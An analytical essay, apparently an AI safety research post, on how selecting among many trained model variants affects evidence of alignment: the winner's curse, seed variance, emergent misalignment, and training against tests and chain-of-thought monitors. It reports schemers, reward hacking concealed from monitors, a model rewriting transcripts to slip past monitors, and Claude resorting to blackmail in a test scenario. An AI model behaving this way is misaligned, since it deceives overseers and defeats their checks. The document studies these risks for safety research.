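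In a made-up example, a developer has 100 candidate models that behave properly in 80% of situations on average, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points between them. The developer tests each one in 100 scenarios. A model that behaves properly 80% of the time will get 80 scenarios right on average, but its score will vary by about 4 points from luck alone. The best of the 100 scores will be about 91%, but the model with that score will, on average, behave properly only about 82% of the time. Choosing it therefore gains the developer about 2 points, although its score is about 11 points above the average.

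Using 1,600 scenarios instead of 100 would reduce the effect of luck to about 1 point. The top score would fall to a little under 86%, but the winner would be a better model, with a true figure between 84% and 85%.

The curse is worst when the options hardly differ. The entry *Optimizer's curse* on the Effective Altruism Forum quotes an example from the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler. Three options are all worth exactly zero, and each estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 too high on average. If the options' true values are one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still 0.54 too high on average. The 0.54 comes from Smith and Winkler's *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007). They had originally published 0.22 because of an error in their simulation.

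If all the scores are equally noisy, the top scorer is still the best guess at which model is best. The winning score becomes a problem when the developer publishes it or uses it to decide whether the model is good enough to release at all.

Meta may have run into this with Llama 4. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes, and developers could test variants privately and publish only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants before the launch. This is a clearer public example of choosing among whole models than anything in the safety reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, though Meta was choosing which score to publish. In a simulation with an average score of 1,200, testing 20 variants raised the expected top score by about 50 points. A weaker family of models could overtake a stronger one that had submitted only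 one model. Part of a rise like this may reflect real differences between variants, but the top score alone doesn't show how much.

The best measurements come from choosing among instructions rather than models. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, had Qwen models repeatedly rewrite their own instructions and keep a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of test questions. With 16 test questions, the final score was 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the accuracy on 600 held-out questions, and with 256 it was 1 to 5 points higher. In a separate comparison with 16 questions, the winning rewrite's real advantage over the average rewrite in its batch was between 1% and 51% of the measured advantage.

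The standard remedy is to test the winner again on fresh questions. Hu and Tang did this with 64 questions and removed the average bias from the reported improvement, although a single estimate was still off by about 6 points. The old, inflated score is useful in one situation, when a developer trains the chosen checkpoint further and wants to know whether the new version is better. If the developer reuses the original questions, the old version keeps its lucky score and the new one probably doesn't benefit as much from luck, so the comparison tends to favor the old version. Chen and Li proved that reusing the questions in a suitable statistical test keeps the risk of approving a worthless update under control, provided the developer decided how to do the extra training before seeing the scores.

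Testing on fresh questions only removes the effect of luck, though. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a case with no random noise, in which a treatment works best at a middling level and does nothing at the highest level. A statistical model that passes the usual accuracy checks recommends the highest level. It predicts a result about as good as the best one possible, but the real result is zero. Splitting the data and checking on the unused part doesn't help, because the chosen level is where the model is wrong. Similarly, if a developer's questions all reward flattery, a flattering model will still win on a thousand new questions in the same style.

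### Dispositions that are not on the scale

If alignment is normally distributed, as height roughly is, then badly misaligned models are at the bottom of the range, excellent ones are at the top, and many mediocre ones are in between. In that case, choosing a model with a high score also makes the developer less likely to pick one of the worst.

Geneticists make the same kind of assumption about some diseases. In the liability threshold model, everyone falls somewhere on a smooth scale of risk, and people past a certain point get the disease. *Utility of polygenic embryo screening for disease depends on the selection strategy* uses this model and finds that rejecting only the embryos with very high risk scores reduces the risk very little, while choosing the embryo with the lowest score can reduce it substantially if there are enough viable embryos.

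That advice depends on the smooth scale. A model might either have or lack a disposition to seize power when an opportunity arises, and a model that has it could be excellent at everything else. Suppose 5% of candidates are schemers and score just like the others on ordinary tests. The top scorer then has a 5% chance of being a schemer, whether the pool has 10 candidates or 1,000.

Schemers have a reason to look good, so they may score higher than other candidates. If they score half a standard deviation higher on average, the chance that the winner is a schemer is about 10% with ten candidates and about 20% with a thousand. Here a larger pool is harmful, even though the winner's average quality, measured in the ordinary way, keeps rising. All of these percentages follow from assumed numbers. To screen out schemers, the developer needs a test for scheming. By Bayes' rule, how much a pass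 on that test means depends on the base rate of schemers.

Rare disasters can also distort the estimate of validity. In Hu and Tang's experiments, most rewrites after the first made the instructions worse, and a few were catastrophic. The normal model overstated how reliable the scores were in such cases, probably because a few disasters widen the range of quality and raise the correlation. Even a test that is poor at telling decent candidates apart can tell them from a disaster. For a developer, a validity of 0.8 measured on models that include some obvious failures is also weak evidence that the test would detect a subtle one.

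### A score with little bearing on alignment

Whether choosing the top scorer helps or hurts depends on how the share of misaligned candidates changes as the score rises. David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute turned this into a formal result and measured the relationship in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026). Their candidates are different responses by one model to the same prompt, not different models. Consistency training gets a model to agree with itself without people labeling the right answers. In several versions, the model writes a few responses to each prompt, one is selected using a score, and the model then trains on the selected responses.

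Let η(s) be the probability that a response with score s is misaligned. If η rises with the score, the highest-scoring of k independent responses is at least as likely to be misaligned as one taken at random, and increasing k never lowers that probability. If η falls with the score, the highest-scoring response is at most as likely to be misaligned as a random one, and increasing k never raises the probability. If η is flat, selection makes no difference, whatever k is. The schemers who score half a standard deviation higher are an example of the first case.

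Africa and Mani deliberately trained 108 open models to misbehave, for example by agreeing with users' wrong answers or by reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is graded. They sorted responses into ten groups by score and counted the misaligned ones in each group. In most cases, the share of misaligned responses varied by less than 10 percentage points across the groups. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model trained to reward hack, it was between 47% and 56% in every group, so a developer who chose the top-scoring response would still have a roughly even chance of getting a misaligned one.

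They also varied k from 1 to 16 in a smaller Llama model. Setting k = 1 involves no selection, since there is only one response to choose from, yet it reduced reward hacking as much as the larger values did, or nearly as much. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from training the model on its own responses, regardless of which ones were selected.

In one smaller model, however, the reward-hacking curve did have a slope, and selection had the effect the theory predicted. More troublingly, picking the response the model was most confident in raised sycophancy by about 4 percentage points, while training a model on its own responses without any scoring left it about the same. Africa and Mani attribute the increase to the scoring and selection, and they advise against treating a larger k as a safety guarantee.

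These results are weak evidence that a developer's alignment tests are equally uninformative. Some of the scores measured the model's confidence in its response, and one came from a small model built to rank responses, so there was no strong reason to expect them to track alignment. The experiments also didn't cover scheming. But before paying for a bigger pool, a developer could apply the same method to whole models, plotting the share that are misaligned at each test score and checking whether that share falls as the score rises. The developer would need a set of models whose alignment it already knew, which in practice probably means models it had misaligned on purpose.

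## How many trained variants there are and how much they differ

Those calculations assumed that there were up to 1,000 candidates and that siblings shared 90% of their variance. A real developer must pay for every candidate, and the cheapest ones are usually the most alike.

### What another candidate costs

A developer gets the most independent candidate by training a new model from scratch. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a reasonable guess for Nvidia's H100, then 10²⁶ operations would take 25,000 chips almost four months. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, that would cost about $140 million. A large company could afford a second run at that price,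 but probably couldn't afford fifty.

According to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, the figure also covers post-training. It therefore doesn't show how much a developer would save by keeping the base model. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter there, pointed out that Anthropic's largest models may have taken more. Nesov also guesses that Claude Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with extra pretraining. If so, even models released months apart can come from one pretraining run.

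A developer that started again from scratch whenever a model failed its safety tests would also fall months behind competitors that didn't. It would be faster to scramble the failed model enough to remove the bad disposition, then retrain it. That could work if the disposition and the model's skills depend on different parts of the network, but if they depend on the same parts, retraining may well bring the disposition back. If this method quickly produced many unsafe variants, at least one would also be more likely to pass the safety test by mistake.

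New post-training runs from the same base model are cheaper, though the price depends on how much of post-training the developer repeats. Reinforcement learning for a leading model can be a large project in itself, but some of the fine-tuning runs described below made only about 40 updates to a model. Those runs used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged.

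Saving checkpoints adds little work to a training run, so a developer can easily have thousands. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 small language models and released about 7,000 checkpoints. But the models came in five sizes, with only nine new runs of each size, or ten counting the original. Each run had 154 checkpoints, and 11 of them came from the first 512 of 143,000 training steps, before the models did better than random guessing.

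### Equal on the test and different elsewhere

Some of the older evidence for premise 2, that candidates differ in disposition, comes from models that score equally well on ordinary tests. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on new data of the same kind as the training data. They varied arbitrary choices such as the seed in systems for computer vision, medical imaging, language and health records. They then ran stress tests, such as adding noise to images or testing on one group of patients at a time. Models that had tied on the ordinary test performed differently on the stress tests.

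Underspecification is partly good news for a developer with several candidates, because one of them may lack a fault that the others have and still score just as well. The developer still has to find that model, and the ordinary test can't help because the candidates score the same on it. D'Amour and colleagues contrast underspecification with faults that a model needs in order to score well. For example, one network for diagnosing skin lesions relied on the ink that surgeons draw around lesions a doctor already thinks are cancerous. The ink did predict cancer in the data, so a network that ignored it would have scored worse, and training it again with another seed would probably produce the same fault.

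The PolyPythias language models show a similar pattern. Van der Wal and colleagues compared ten training runs at each size, from 14 million to 410 million parameters (weights). Accuracy varied little between seeds, but the models agreed only moderately on individual multiple-choice questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Two of the ten largest models were clear failures, with sudden drops in accuracy during training. Almost any test of ability would catch these, so a developer could easily reject them, but doing so might not save much money. The researchers tried to predict a model's final performance from statistics of its weights, and they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to do so reliably. By then the developer would have paid for 84% of the run.

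Scores for gender bias also varied a lot, but van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the tests were unreliable and that the models differed less than their scores did. A developer that picked the model that scored as least biased might just have picked one that did well by chance. All ten were also base models, without post-training.

### How much siblings differ in what they refuse

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment on models that had been through safety training. They took three pretraining runs on each of 25 datasets and post-trained each base model twice with different seeds, for a total of 150 models of a billion parameters each. They gave every model about 3,200 harmful requests worded to get around its safety training and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one.

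| What two models have in common | Correlation between the requests they fail on |
|---|---|
| Same base model, different post-training seed | 0.984 |
| Same data, different pretraining run | 0.811 |
| Different data and different pretraining run | 0.779 |

For this disposition, two models from the same base fail on almost exactly the same requests. Models from separate pretraining runs, which cost more to produce, differ much more in which requests they fail on. Changing the data as well adds little difference.

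The data matters more for how often a model fails overall. It accounts for 49% of the variance between models, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%. Siblings from one base model therefore share about 81% of the variance, close to the 90% assumed earlier. These estimates are rough, and the seed's share could be from 11% to 37%.

A rough calculation from these figures puts the standard deviation between post-training siblings at about 2 percentage points. Even with a perfect test, the best of ten siblings would fail to refuse harmful requests about 3 points less often than the average one. The average model failed to refuse about 53% of the time according to the automated judge, or 28% after correcting for refusals the judge missed. That improvement would be worth having, but the chosen model would still comply with many harmful requests.

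Reinforcement learning might produce more variety, because a model's early responses affect what it learns later. The experiments didn't include reinforcement learning, so the post-training seed changed only the order of the examples.

A developer can get a different model without changing the seed. Chang and colleagues repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, and the results correlated with the original and with each other at only about 0.84, barely more than runs with different seeds did. Computer chips don't always carry out the same calculations in exactly the same way, and the tiny differences add up over a long run.

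In some smaller studies, the seed affected the size of a change but not its direction. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) found that fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data, made every model more harmful, whichever seed was used. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model scored 0.73 or 0.82 for harmfulness, depending on the seed. Choosing the better run would have reduced the harm but not prevented it.

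*Safety for Whom?* (2026) compares two seeds for each of three ways of training a Qwen model to refuse certain requests. The seeds differed by at most 2.3 percentage points in unsafe responses to harmful requests, but by up to 8 points in how often the model refused harmless ones. Later checkpoints could be less likely to refuse harmless requests but more likely to comply with harmful ones, so a developer choosing a checkpoint may have to decide which fault is more acceptable.

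### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Jan Betley and colleagues reported in 2025 that GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on code with security holes, sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world when asked about something unrelated. This fault, which they called emergent misalignment, is useful for the hiring argument because it is serious and nobody trained for it directly. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, repeated the experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open models, using two seeds for almost all the open models and saving checkpoints during training.

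Researchers fine-tuned one copy of each model on 5,400 examples of insecure code and a second copy on secure code for comparison. They gave both copies 240 unfinished sentences to complete, about things like power, deception and violence. One began with the speaker being betrayed by someone they trusted. The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that it would "end the friendship", while the insecure version described threatening the person with a gun and killing them. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, scored each answer from 0 to 10 for alignment. Its scores agreed only moderately with those of a second AI judge, though the two ranked answers in broadly the same order.

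Two of the 12 open models became significantly more misaligned than their secure copies with both seeds, and three more did so with only one. The first two columns of numbers show how many points lower the insecure copy scored. The last two show how much of the coding skill the model had learned by the latest checkpoint without significant misalignment. A dash means the final model wasn't significantly misaligned.

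| Model | Gap, first seed | Gap, second seed | Skill kept, first seed | Skill kept, second seed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06 | 4.42 | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02 | 1.21 | 97% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06 | – | 87% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29 | – | 98.5% |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00 | – | 100% |

In the three models with one bad seed, a developer could select the other run, but the difference between the runs is less clear than the count suggests. The first Llama run narrowly missed the usual 0.05 cutoff for significance (p = 0.051). The first run of DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had a larger gap than either Qwen3-235B run, but the measurement was too noisy for the gap to be statistically significant. In these models, the seed may have affected how bad the problem was more than whether there was one.

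Of the other seven open models, six showed no emergent misalignment with either seed, and one had results for only one seed. The models affected with both seeds were among the largest, and the gap tended to grow with model size. Schreiber and Goldstein warn that this trend rests on 13 models, including GPT-4o, and that a few very large ones may account for it. If size is the cause, retraining the same large model with a different seed won't remove the misalignment.

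Choosing among checkpoints worked better. In five of the seven affected runs, a developer could have stopped training before the misalignment became significant and kept at least 90% of the skill. The skill was writing insecure code, which few developers would want to teach, but it stands in for whatever they do want to teach. Having two runs to choose from also helped, since one Qwen3-235B run had learned 97% of the skill by its last acceptable checkpoint and the other only 75%.

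Schreiber and Goldstein also tested whether the models repeated common falsehoods. Thirteen runs became significantly less truthful, and in 11 of them an earlier checkpoint avoided this while keeping over 90% of the skill. In the other two, the model became less truthful before it had learned much of the task. But in both cases, the other run of the same model had a usable checkpoint, with 93% of the skill for Llama-3.1-70B and all of it for DeepSeek-V3.1-Base. These are only two cases, but they support the hiring argument by showing that one run can offer a good option when another run trained the same way doesn't.

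The two tests often flagged different runs. Eight of the 13 less truthful runs showed no significant misalignment on the unfinished sentences, so a developer using only that test could have released any of those eight.

The results were much worse when the training data was reckless medical advice. All 12 open models became misaligned, and none had an acceptable checkpoint that had made at least 90% of the progress in training. The average progress was 39%, and DeepSeek-V3.1-Base had no acceptable checkpoint. The alignment test measures something close to dangerous medical advice, so a model could hardly learn to give such advice without doing worse on the test. Seven models also became less truthful more broadly, but four of them had a checkpoint that avoided this after at least 90% of the progress.

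In this study, a checkpoint was acceptable if the insecure copy was not significantly worse than the secure one. This standard is fairly weak because a noisy measurement can hide a real difference. DeepSeek-V3.1-Base would have passed with its gap of 1.34 points. The researchers also used the same test to choose the checkpoints and to call them safe, so some may have passed by luck.

Schreiber and Goldstein tested two of the models more severely, using instructions designed to bring out bad behavior, such as telling the model to be evil. Under that instruction, the early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 gave misaligned answers 45% of the time, compared with 74% for its fully trained version and 36% for its secure copy, so stopping early seems to have prevented most of the damage. It seems to have helped Qwen3-235B much less. Under several hostile instructions, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B gave misaligned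 answers 43–48% of the time, compared with 52–53% for the fully trained version and 21–27% for the secure copy.

So the Qwen checkpoint had passed the ordinary test while keeping much of the bad disposition. A developer choosing by that test would have accepted both models and badly misjudged Qwen. Having more checkpoints to choose from wouldn't have fixed this, but a harsher test might have.

With GPT-4o, the researchers couldn't choose a checkpoint because OpenAI's fine-tuning service returns only the final model. Instead, they reduced the size of each training update to 3% of the default, which removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 98% of the skill. A developer that can do this has less need to pick a run that happened to turn out well.

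### Which faults a developer can select away

The failed PolyPythias runs are an easy case for selection, and the loss of truthfulness in Llama-3.1-70B is a more interesting one. Selection barely reduced the harm from reckless medical advice, because every model that learned the advice also became misaligned. Many faults are between these extremes, where all the siblings have the fault but some less severely, as with the Llama model whose harmfulness score depended on its seed.

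When a fault comes from the training method, a better method can help more than many extra seeds. *SafeEvo* (2026) compares two ways of making a Llama model refuse harmful requests. One adjusts a chosen "circuit" inside the network, and the other adjusts a random part of the same size. The worst of four runs with the first method complied with 14 of the 159 test prompts (8.8%), while the best of 18 runs with the second complied with 18 prompts (11.3%). A developer who picked the best of the 18 models would therefore still have done worse than one who used the first method once, although the difference is small.

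*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar result for misalignment that follows from reward hacking. One group of models had trained on artificial documents, while two other groups had special instructions in their prompts. The first group's scores didn't overlap with either of the other groups' scores. Researchers tend to publish methods that made a clear difference, so these two examples probably make the choice of method look more important than it usually is.

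Most of these conclusions rest on very few runs.

| Study | Runs that differ only by chance |
|---|---|
| van der Wal and colleagues | 10 at each model size |
| Chang and colleagues | 3 pretraining runs per dataset, usually with 2 post-training runs each |
| *Shallow Beliefs* | 4 or 5 per group |
| *SafeEvo* | 4 for most comparisons |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | 2 for most models |
| *Safety for Whom?* | 2 per recipe |

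Testing each model on thousands of questions doesn't make up for this, because it gives a precise score for the models the researchers trained but little information about what the next run would produce. *Shallow Beliefs* notes that the error bars in its own main chart treat the separate test scores as the sample, and so may understate how much the runs differ.

A developer can still learn from a few runs when to stop looking for a better seed. If half of all runs had a fault, the chance that five runs would all have it would be only about 3%. A developer who sees the fault in all five should probably change the training.

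Clean results are less informative. Suppose one run in 20 produces a model with a dangerous disposition, and a test always detects it. Two runs would both be clean 90% of the time, and ten would all be clean 60% of the time. After two clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the share of runs with the fault is 78%. Ten clean runs lower that limit to 26%.

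## Rejecting a model that fails a test, compared with training it to pass

A developer whose model fails a test for misalignment can discard it and train new ones until one passes, or keep training the same model until it passes. In March 2025 Matt MacDermott argued that a pass is much better evidence of alignment if the developer discarded the models that failed than if it trained them on the test. His argument bears on premise 4 of the hiring argument, that choosing a model by its test results does not itself spoil the tests.

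### What a pass is worth

The 2026 post *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* retells MacDermott's example of a developer with a list of ideas for training an aligned model. (CoT, or chain of thought, is the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers.) Most of the ideas are bad, and a model trained with a random one has only a 10% chance of being aligned. The developer also has a fairly good test, which 90% of aligned models pass and 90% of misaligned models fail. The developer trains a model with a random idea, tests it once after training, discards it if it fails, and tries again with another random idea.

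Out of 1,000 models trained this way, 100 would be aligned and 90 of those would pass. Another 900 would be misaligned, and 90 of those would pass too. So a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds:

odds after a pass = odds before × (share of aligned models that pass ÷ share of misaligned models that pass)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 90 ÷ 10 = 9, which turns odds of 1 to 9 into even odds.

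Only 18% of the models pass, so the developer needs about 5.6 training runs on average to get one that passes. At the earlier rough figure of $140 million for a run from scratch, those runs would cost almost $800 million.

Extra runs make it more likely that some model passes. The chance of at least one pass is 63% with five runs, 86% with ten and 98% with twenty. But the model that passes has the same 50% chance of being aligned in every case. In the earlier calculations, the best of 1,000 candidates was a better choice than the best of ten because the test gave a graded score, and a larger pool let the developer choose a model with a higher score. Here the test is pass-or-fail, so training more models doesn't raise the standard that the chosen one has to meet.

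A second test helps much more. If it is as accurate as the first and its errors are independent of the first test's, a pass multiplies the odds of alignment by nine again, raising the chance from 50% to 90%. The developer would need about 11 runs on average to find a model that passes both tests.

Independence is a lot to ask of two alignment tests, however. A misaligned model that gets through one test may well get through another for the same reason, for example because both use short conversations and the model misbehaves only in long ones. If half of the misaligned models that pass the first test also pass the second, the chance of alignment after two passes is 64% instead of 90%. (The half is an assumption.)

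MacDermott also considers the objection that the starting numbers are too optimistic. Suppose only 1% of models are aligned, and an aligned model is only twice as likely to pass as a misaligned one. A pass then raises the chance that a model is aligned from 1% to about 2%. A model would have to pass seven independent tests of that quality for the chance to exceed 50%. So discarding models that fail preserves the test's value as evidence, but that value may be small.

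### Training on the same test

Suppose the developer instead trains the model with an added penalty for failing the test. MacDermott assumes that for any misaligned model that fails, there is another misaligned model with nearly the same weights that passes. If becoming aligned takes a large change to the weights and passing while still misaligned takes a small one, training will probably make the small one.

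Nearly every model would then pass, whether aligned or misaligned. The likelihood ratio falls to about 1, so the chance that a passing model is aligned stays near the original 10%. MacDermott grants that this half of the argument isn't a mathematical result, because nobody can be sure how the penalty would change the path of training. The 50% figure for discarding models that fail does follow from the assumptions.

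MacDermott compares this to giving a million pounds to someone who speaks French. If Alice stops strangers in the street and asks them to translate a sentence, the first person who can do it probably speaks French. If Bob puts up a poster announcing the same sentence and the prize, the first person who sees it can look up the translation without speaking French.

This is also a more exact way to state Goodhart's law. Even if most models that pass a test are aligned, the share that are aligned may drop to the base rate when a developer optimizes for passing. MacDermott argues that this depends on how the developer optimizes. Drawing models at random until one passes does not change the share.

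Some experimental evidence supports the worry about training. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an OpenAI experiment in which training penalized a model on coding tasks whenever a monitor found signs of reward hacking in its chain of thought. The model kept exploiting flaws in the grading but stopped mentioning it in its reasoning.

Other results in the same post are more encouraging. The research group FAR trained models with lie detectors that read the models' internal activity. When the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the models learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. When it caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. Keeping the model close to an honest starting point also helped. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide security holes in code. With a single monitor, the model got past it by using its reasoning to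 design subtler holes or to persuade the monitor that they were harmless. When one monitor checked the code and another checked the reasoning, the model couldn't use its reasoning to do better without setting off the reasoning monitor.

These results fit MacDermott's argument, given its assumption that training on a test goes wrong when passing dishonestly takes a smaller change than passing honestly. Josh Levy, a commenter on the OpenAI work, pointed out that its monitor checked the model's reasoning but not its actions, so the model could pass just by leaving the misbehavior out of its reasoning. A monitor that checked both might have made solving the problem properly the easier way to pass. But a developer would need to know in advance that its detector is good enough, and in the FAR experiment a detector that made models honest and one that made them evasive differed by about 10 percentage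 points.

### When one failure counts against the next model

A commenter on MacDermott's post liked the main idea but questioned whether each training idea has an independent 10% chance of working. Alignment may be fairly easy, in which case many ideas work, or hard, in which case almost none do. The ideas also come from the same few people, who read the same papers and train models on much the same data.

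In the most extreme version, there is a 10% chance that all the developer's methods work and a 90% chance that none do. If the first model passes, it has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if the first model fails and the second passes, the second has only a 10% chance. The failure divides the odds of alignment by nine, because misaligned models fail nine times as often as aligned ones, and the pass multiplies them by nine again. After two failures and a pass, the chance is about 1%.

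| Failures before the first pass | Chance of alignment if the methods are independent | Chance of alignment if all the methods work or none do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 50% | 1% |

A developer that keeps testing models until one passes will eventually get a pass whether or not its methods work, so the pass is no evidence that they do. The model it releases has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as if it had skipped the test. The developer can avoid this by deciding beforehand when to give up.

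| Most models the developer will train | Chance that one of them passes | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 50% |
| 2 | 27% | 37% |
| 5 | 47% | 21% |
| 10 | 69% | 15% |
| No limit | 100% | 10% |

Here, the developer's ability to make more candidates makes the released model less trustworthy, even though that ability is supposed to be the developer's big advantage over an employer.

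Real methods are probably somewhere between independent and identical. Suppose there is a 20% chance that alignment is easy and 40% of methods work, and an 80% chance that it is hard and only 2.5% do. The base rate is still 10%. A model that passes on the first try again has a 50% chance of being aligned. After a long run of failures, the developer should be nearly certain that alignment is hard, and a pass is then worth about 19%. If it always continues until something passes, the released model is aligned about 32% of the time. Selection still helps, but by less than MacDermott's example suggests. (All these numbers are assumed.)

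MacDermott agreed that testing matters only if some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that every idea would work even if alignment were easy. That seems right, but a developer that has seen many failures might still treat the next passing result as though they hadn't happened.

Failed models are also useful, though, because a developer can learn a lot about its methods from a large batch if it looks at all the results instead of only at the winner. In the version where all methods work or none do, suppose the developer trains ten models. About nine would pass if its methods worked and about one if they didn't. Even six passes and four failures would raise the chance of alignment to 90%. This assumes that the test makes separate mistakes on each model. If ten siblings all pass because of the same blind spot in the test, the ten passes provide about as much evidence as one.

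Outsiders therefore need to know how many models failed before one passed. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.6 omits the number of candidates, so a reader can't make this correction.

### When it is better to train on the test

A longer reply to MacDermott accepted the arithmetic but disputed the conclusion. Bayes' rule combines a base rate with a likelihood ratio. Training on a test may make the likelihood ratio uninformative and still be worthwhile if it raises the base rate enough.

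For example, suppose training on the test makes every model pass but also raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%. The developer then has a 60% chance of an aligned model on the first run, compared with 50% after several runs under MacDermott's procedure. If the share had risen only to 30%, discarding failures would have been better. The 60% is invented, and a developer would have trouble measuring the real figure, because the obvious way to do so is with the test, which no longer distinguishes aligned models from misaligned ones.

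The reply gives a reason to think the base rate could rise. A test may be hard to fake early in training, when the model isn't very capable, and easy to fake later, much as a question that reliably catches out a five-year-old won't work on a teenager. If a model's values also tend to settle early and persist, a developer might do well to use the test while the model is still weak, and accept that passing it at the end will mean little.

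The cost of repeated training runs also matters. In MacDermott's example, a developer that can afford only three runs has a 55% chance of finishing with no model that passes. It must then release nothing or release a model that failed, which would have about a 1% chance of being aligned. For such a developer, improving the odds on the first run may be more valuable than keeping the test out of training.

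Some tests are bad enough to do harm whether a developer uses them to reject models or to train them. Suppose a developer prefers models that confess to few mistakes. An honest model with small flaws will confess to them and a dishonest one won't, so misaligned models pass more often than aligned ones. The developer would then be better off releasing the first model it trains than picking one that passes.

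The reply recommends using good tests mainly to learn which training methods are bad, and then dropping those methods. This seems better than drawing at random from the same list, because failures are evidence about the method. But it lets test results influence the next model, which MacDermott's simple procedure rules out.

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* favors training on some tests and holding others back, because a test is much more informative about a model that hasn't trained on it. Choosing which tests to hold back is difficult. If they have the same blind spots as the tests used in training, a model that has learned to pass the training tests dishonestly will pass the held-back ones too.

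The post takes an example from the researcher Neel Nanda about probes, which are small programs that learn to detect something, such as deception, from a model's internal activity. If a developer trains a model against one fixed probe, the developer can probably build a new probe afterwards and get a useful reading. If the developer instead rebuilds the probe every hundred training steps and trains against each version, the model may end up with nothing inside it that any such probe can read easily, and even a new probe would then not be much of a check.

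### Adjusting the method after each failure

Hardly any developer picks training methods at random. When a model fails, the developer tries to work out why, changes something, and uses earlier scores to decide what to try next. MacDermott acknowledges this. Ordinary machine learning works the same way. Researchers train a model on one set of data and compare versions on a second, the validation set. They can overfit to the validation set, ending up with a version that suits those particular examples, but in practice this is a much smaller problem than overfitting to the training data.

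One reason is that each pass or fail gives a developer at most one bit of information, the answer to one yes-or-no question. Twenty such answers could at most single out one of about a million combinations of training choices. Training on the test, by contrast, computes at every step which way to adjust each of billions of weights.

Skeptics have compared choosing models by validation to evolution, which also has no gradient to follow but still produces ways around obstacles given enough time. Developers also learn more from a failed test than the fact that the model failed. They read the transcript, see what the model did wrong, and can write training data aimed at that mistake. The closer the new data is to the test, the closer the whole procedure comes to training on the test.

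Each adjustment may raise the share of misaligned models that pass. If that share rises from 10% to 30% in MacDermott's example, then by Bayes' rule a model that passes has a 25% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. If the share reaches 90%, the chance is 10%, the same as before the test. The developer would see only that more of its models were passing, as it would if it were making progress.

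An experiment in Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview suggests how repeated attempts can weaken a test. Anthropic uses automated monitors to look for bad behavior during reinforcement learning. It took transcripts of reward hacking that the monitors reliably caught and had Mythos Preview rewrite them to look less suspicious. With one attempt, the rewriting reduced detection rates by 1% to 60%, but the monitors still caught every kind of hack often enough for it to count as a severe problem. When the model could make up to 50 edits over ten rounds and read the monitor's reasoning between rounds, about 40% of the hacks fell below that threshold.

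The rewriting model had many attempts and good feedback, but no weights changed in this experiment. Anthropic doesn't train its models against these monitors, so it considers the version with 50 edits unrealistically hostile. A developer fixing a model after a failed test also isn't trying to fool anyone, but does get several attempts and detailed feedback, and stops when the model passes.

### The argument over Claude 4

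Critics have made this complaint about Claude 4. Anthropic's 2025 system card for the release described running the same tests on many snapshots of a model during training and using the results to guide the training. One critic inferred an unstated rule of training until a checkpoint passed enough of the tests and then releasing it. Any model released under such a rule passes most of the tests, whatever its dispositions. It might be deceiving its testers, or it might have learned to behave well only in the situations tested.

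A third possibility was that the released model had passed by luck. Other versions might often fail tests of the same kind, and the released model might too if it were given new ones. This is the winner's curse applied to a pass mark. Suppose a flawed model has a 5% chance of passing the whole set of tests. If a developer tests 30 independent versions, there is a 79% chance that at least one passes. Thirty snapshots from one run are far from independent, so the real risk would be smaller. The usual remedy for luck is to test the chosen model again on new questions. This would also expose many models that had memorized the old questions, but it might not expose one that recognizes when it is being tested.

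Two of the card's co-authors replied. One said that the critic had described the process wrongly, because most of the assessment didn't use fixed sets of questions. The team searched, partly with automated tools, for any input that would make the model behave badly, so a model couldn't pass by being lucky with a particular list of questions. The search turned up Claude's tendency to take drastic action on its own initiative, and the team never built a fixed test for it.

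The co-author also said Anthropic had made little or no attempt to fix some of the problems it reported. In one test scenario, for instance, Claude resorted to blackmail. Anthropic took some steps it hoped would make the model less malicious in general, but it didn't train on similar scenarios. It didn't understand why the model chose blackmail, and it thought training on near-copies of the test would be too narrow a fix. Anthropic also took some measure against the drastic actions, but the co-author said it probably had little effect. Leaving a known fault in place means the test for it still works, though releasing a model with that fault sounds careless.

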